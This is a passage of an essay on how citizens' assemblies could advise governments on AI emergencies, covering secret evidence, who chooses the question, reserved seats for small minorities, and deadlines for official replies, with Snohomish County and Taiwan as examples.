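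A citizens' assembly held in 2025 could have said how strong the evidence should be before a government withdraws a widely used product, how soon the government should publish its reasons, and whether hospitals should keep access. Snohomish residents agreed on similar kinds of rules for disclosure and appeals. Assembly members could not have established how dangerous the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was in the June dispute. They would also have missed some situations, and might not have thought of a company's own foreign employees. Members could correct such omissions in a review a month later, before the next emergency, if officials gave them the records.

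### Secret evidence and the choice of question

Officials will not show 40 members of the public a method for breaking encryption. A government could give some assembly members security clearances. No citizens' assembly seems to have done this, but American grand juries, whose randomly chosen members decide whether to charge people with serious crimes, hear evidence in secret. Clearances take months, so the government would have to set up a standing panel in advance. Requiring clearances would also exclude most foreigners and probably some people with debts or relatives abroad. In June 2026, that would have excluded many of the people the order directly affected.

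Officials could instead describe a secret danger in general terms. For example, they could ask members how long researchers should keep a weakness private if disclosing it would help both attackers and the hospitals that need to replace their systems. Members could have a useful opinion about that without knowing the mathematics. But they would be relying on the officials' estimates, and an official who wanted a pause could exaggerate the danger. A few outsiders with security clearances and different employers could check the summary against the evidence before members saw it.

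The Snohomish dispute over data centres shows how much power lies in choosing the question. According to HeraldNet, the organisers promised members a blank page for their recommendations, but the remit had already set the topic. Jillian Youngblood of Civic Genius defended this, saying facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. That is fair, since an assembly that discusses everything is unlikely to finish, but a government could still let members spend a fixed part of their time on a question they choose. The Snohomish appendix was an improvised version of this, and it gave the council advice on a matter the council soon treated as urgent.

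The choice of question would matter even more in an emergency, because a government that has already restricted a model may prefer to ask how the restriction should work rather than whether it should continue. One partial remedy is to ask the public for ideas first, as Taiwan's ministry did by text message before the assembly met, though the organisers still chose the four main topics.

### Small groups in a small assembly

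A random sample can easily miss a small minority. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random draw of 40 people has a 67% chance of including none of its members. That chance would be 75% for the 29 people who finished in Snohomish and about 1% for 447 people. Stratifying does not solve the problem, because 1% of 40 seats is less than half a seat. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* notes that the county has three federally recognised Native American tribes. A representative group of 40 could have included nobody from any of them.

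Organisers can reserve places for such groups. When the Canadian province of British Columbia held an assembly on its voting system in 2004, the lottery selected no Indigenous members, so the organisers added two. Taiwan reserved 12 groups for digital practitioners, a less obvious use of reserved places because people in the industry usually have other ways to reach a ministry. Snohomish's hand-delivered invitations improved some people's chances without guaranteeing them a seat.

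Reserved places raise the question of who should choose the people to fill them. Someone appointed by a disability organisation can report back and answer to its members, but may also feel bound to defend its official position. Someone the organisers choose by lottery is free to change her mind but answers to nobody. In either case, two people out of 40 are easy to outvote. For groups with a lot to lose, a written statement of their objections, attached to the main recommendations, may be worth more than two votes.

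### Advice that officials can ignore

Making an assembly's decisions binding is the simplest way to stop officials from ignoring it. But nobody elected the 29 people in Snohomish, and residents could not vote them out if a recommendation turned out badly. Mead thought they probably knew more about AI than the councilmembers who would vote on their proposals, which is a good reason to listen to them but does not make them accountable.

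A deadline for a written reply is a better compromise. In Snohomish, assembly members were promised a response but apparently not a date, and five months later those who doubted that the council would take them seriously still had no proposal-by-proposal answer. In an emergency, a government could promise to answer a standing panel within a week and to publish the panel's advice with its reply. It could still reject the advice, but the public would know what it had rejected and could judge its reasons.

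This would be much harder to arrange for a global assembly. Snohomish's members had one council that had asked for their advice. Landemore and Tang's assembly would need several competing companies and two rival governments to agree to listen before they knew what it would recommend. If only some of them agreed, the companies that wanted to follow its advice would still have to worry about those that did not.
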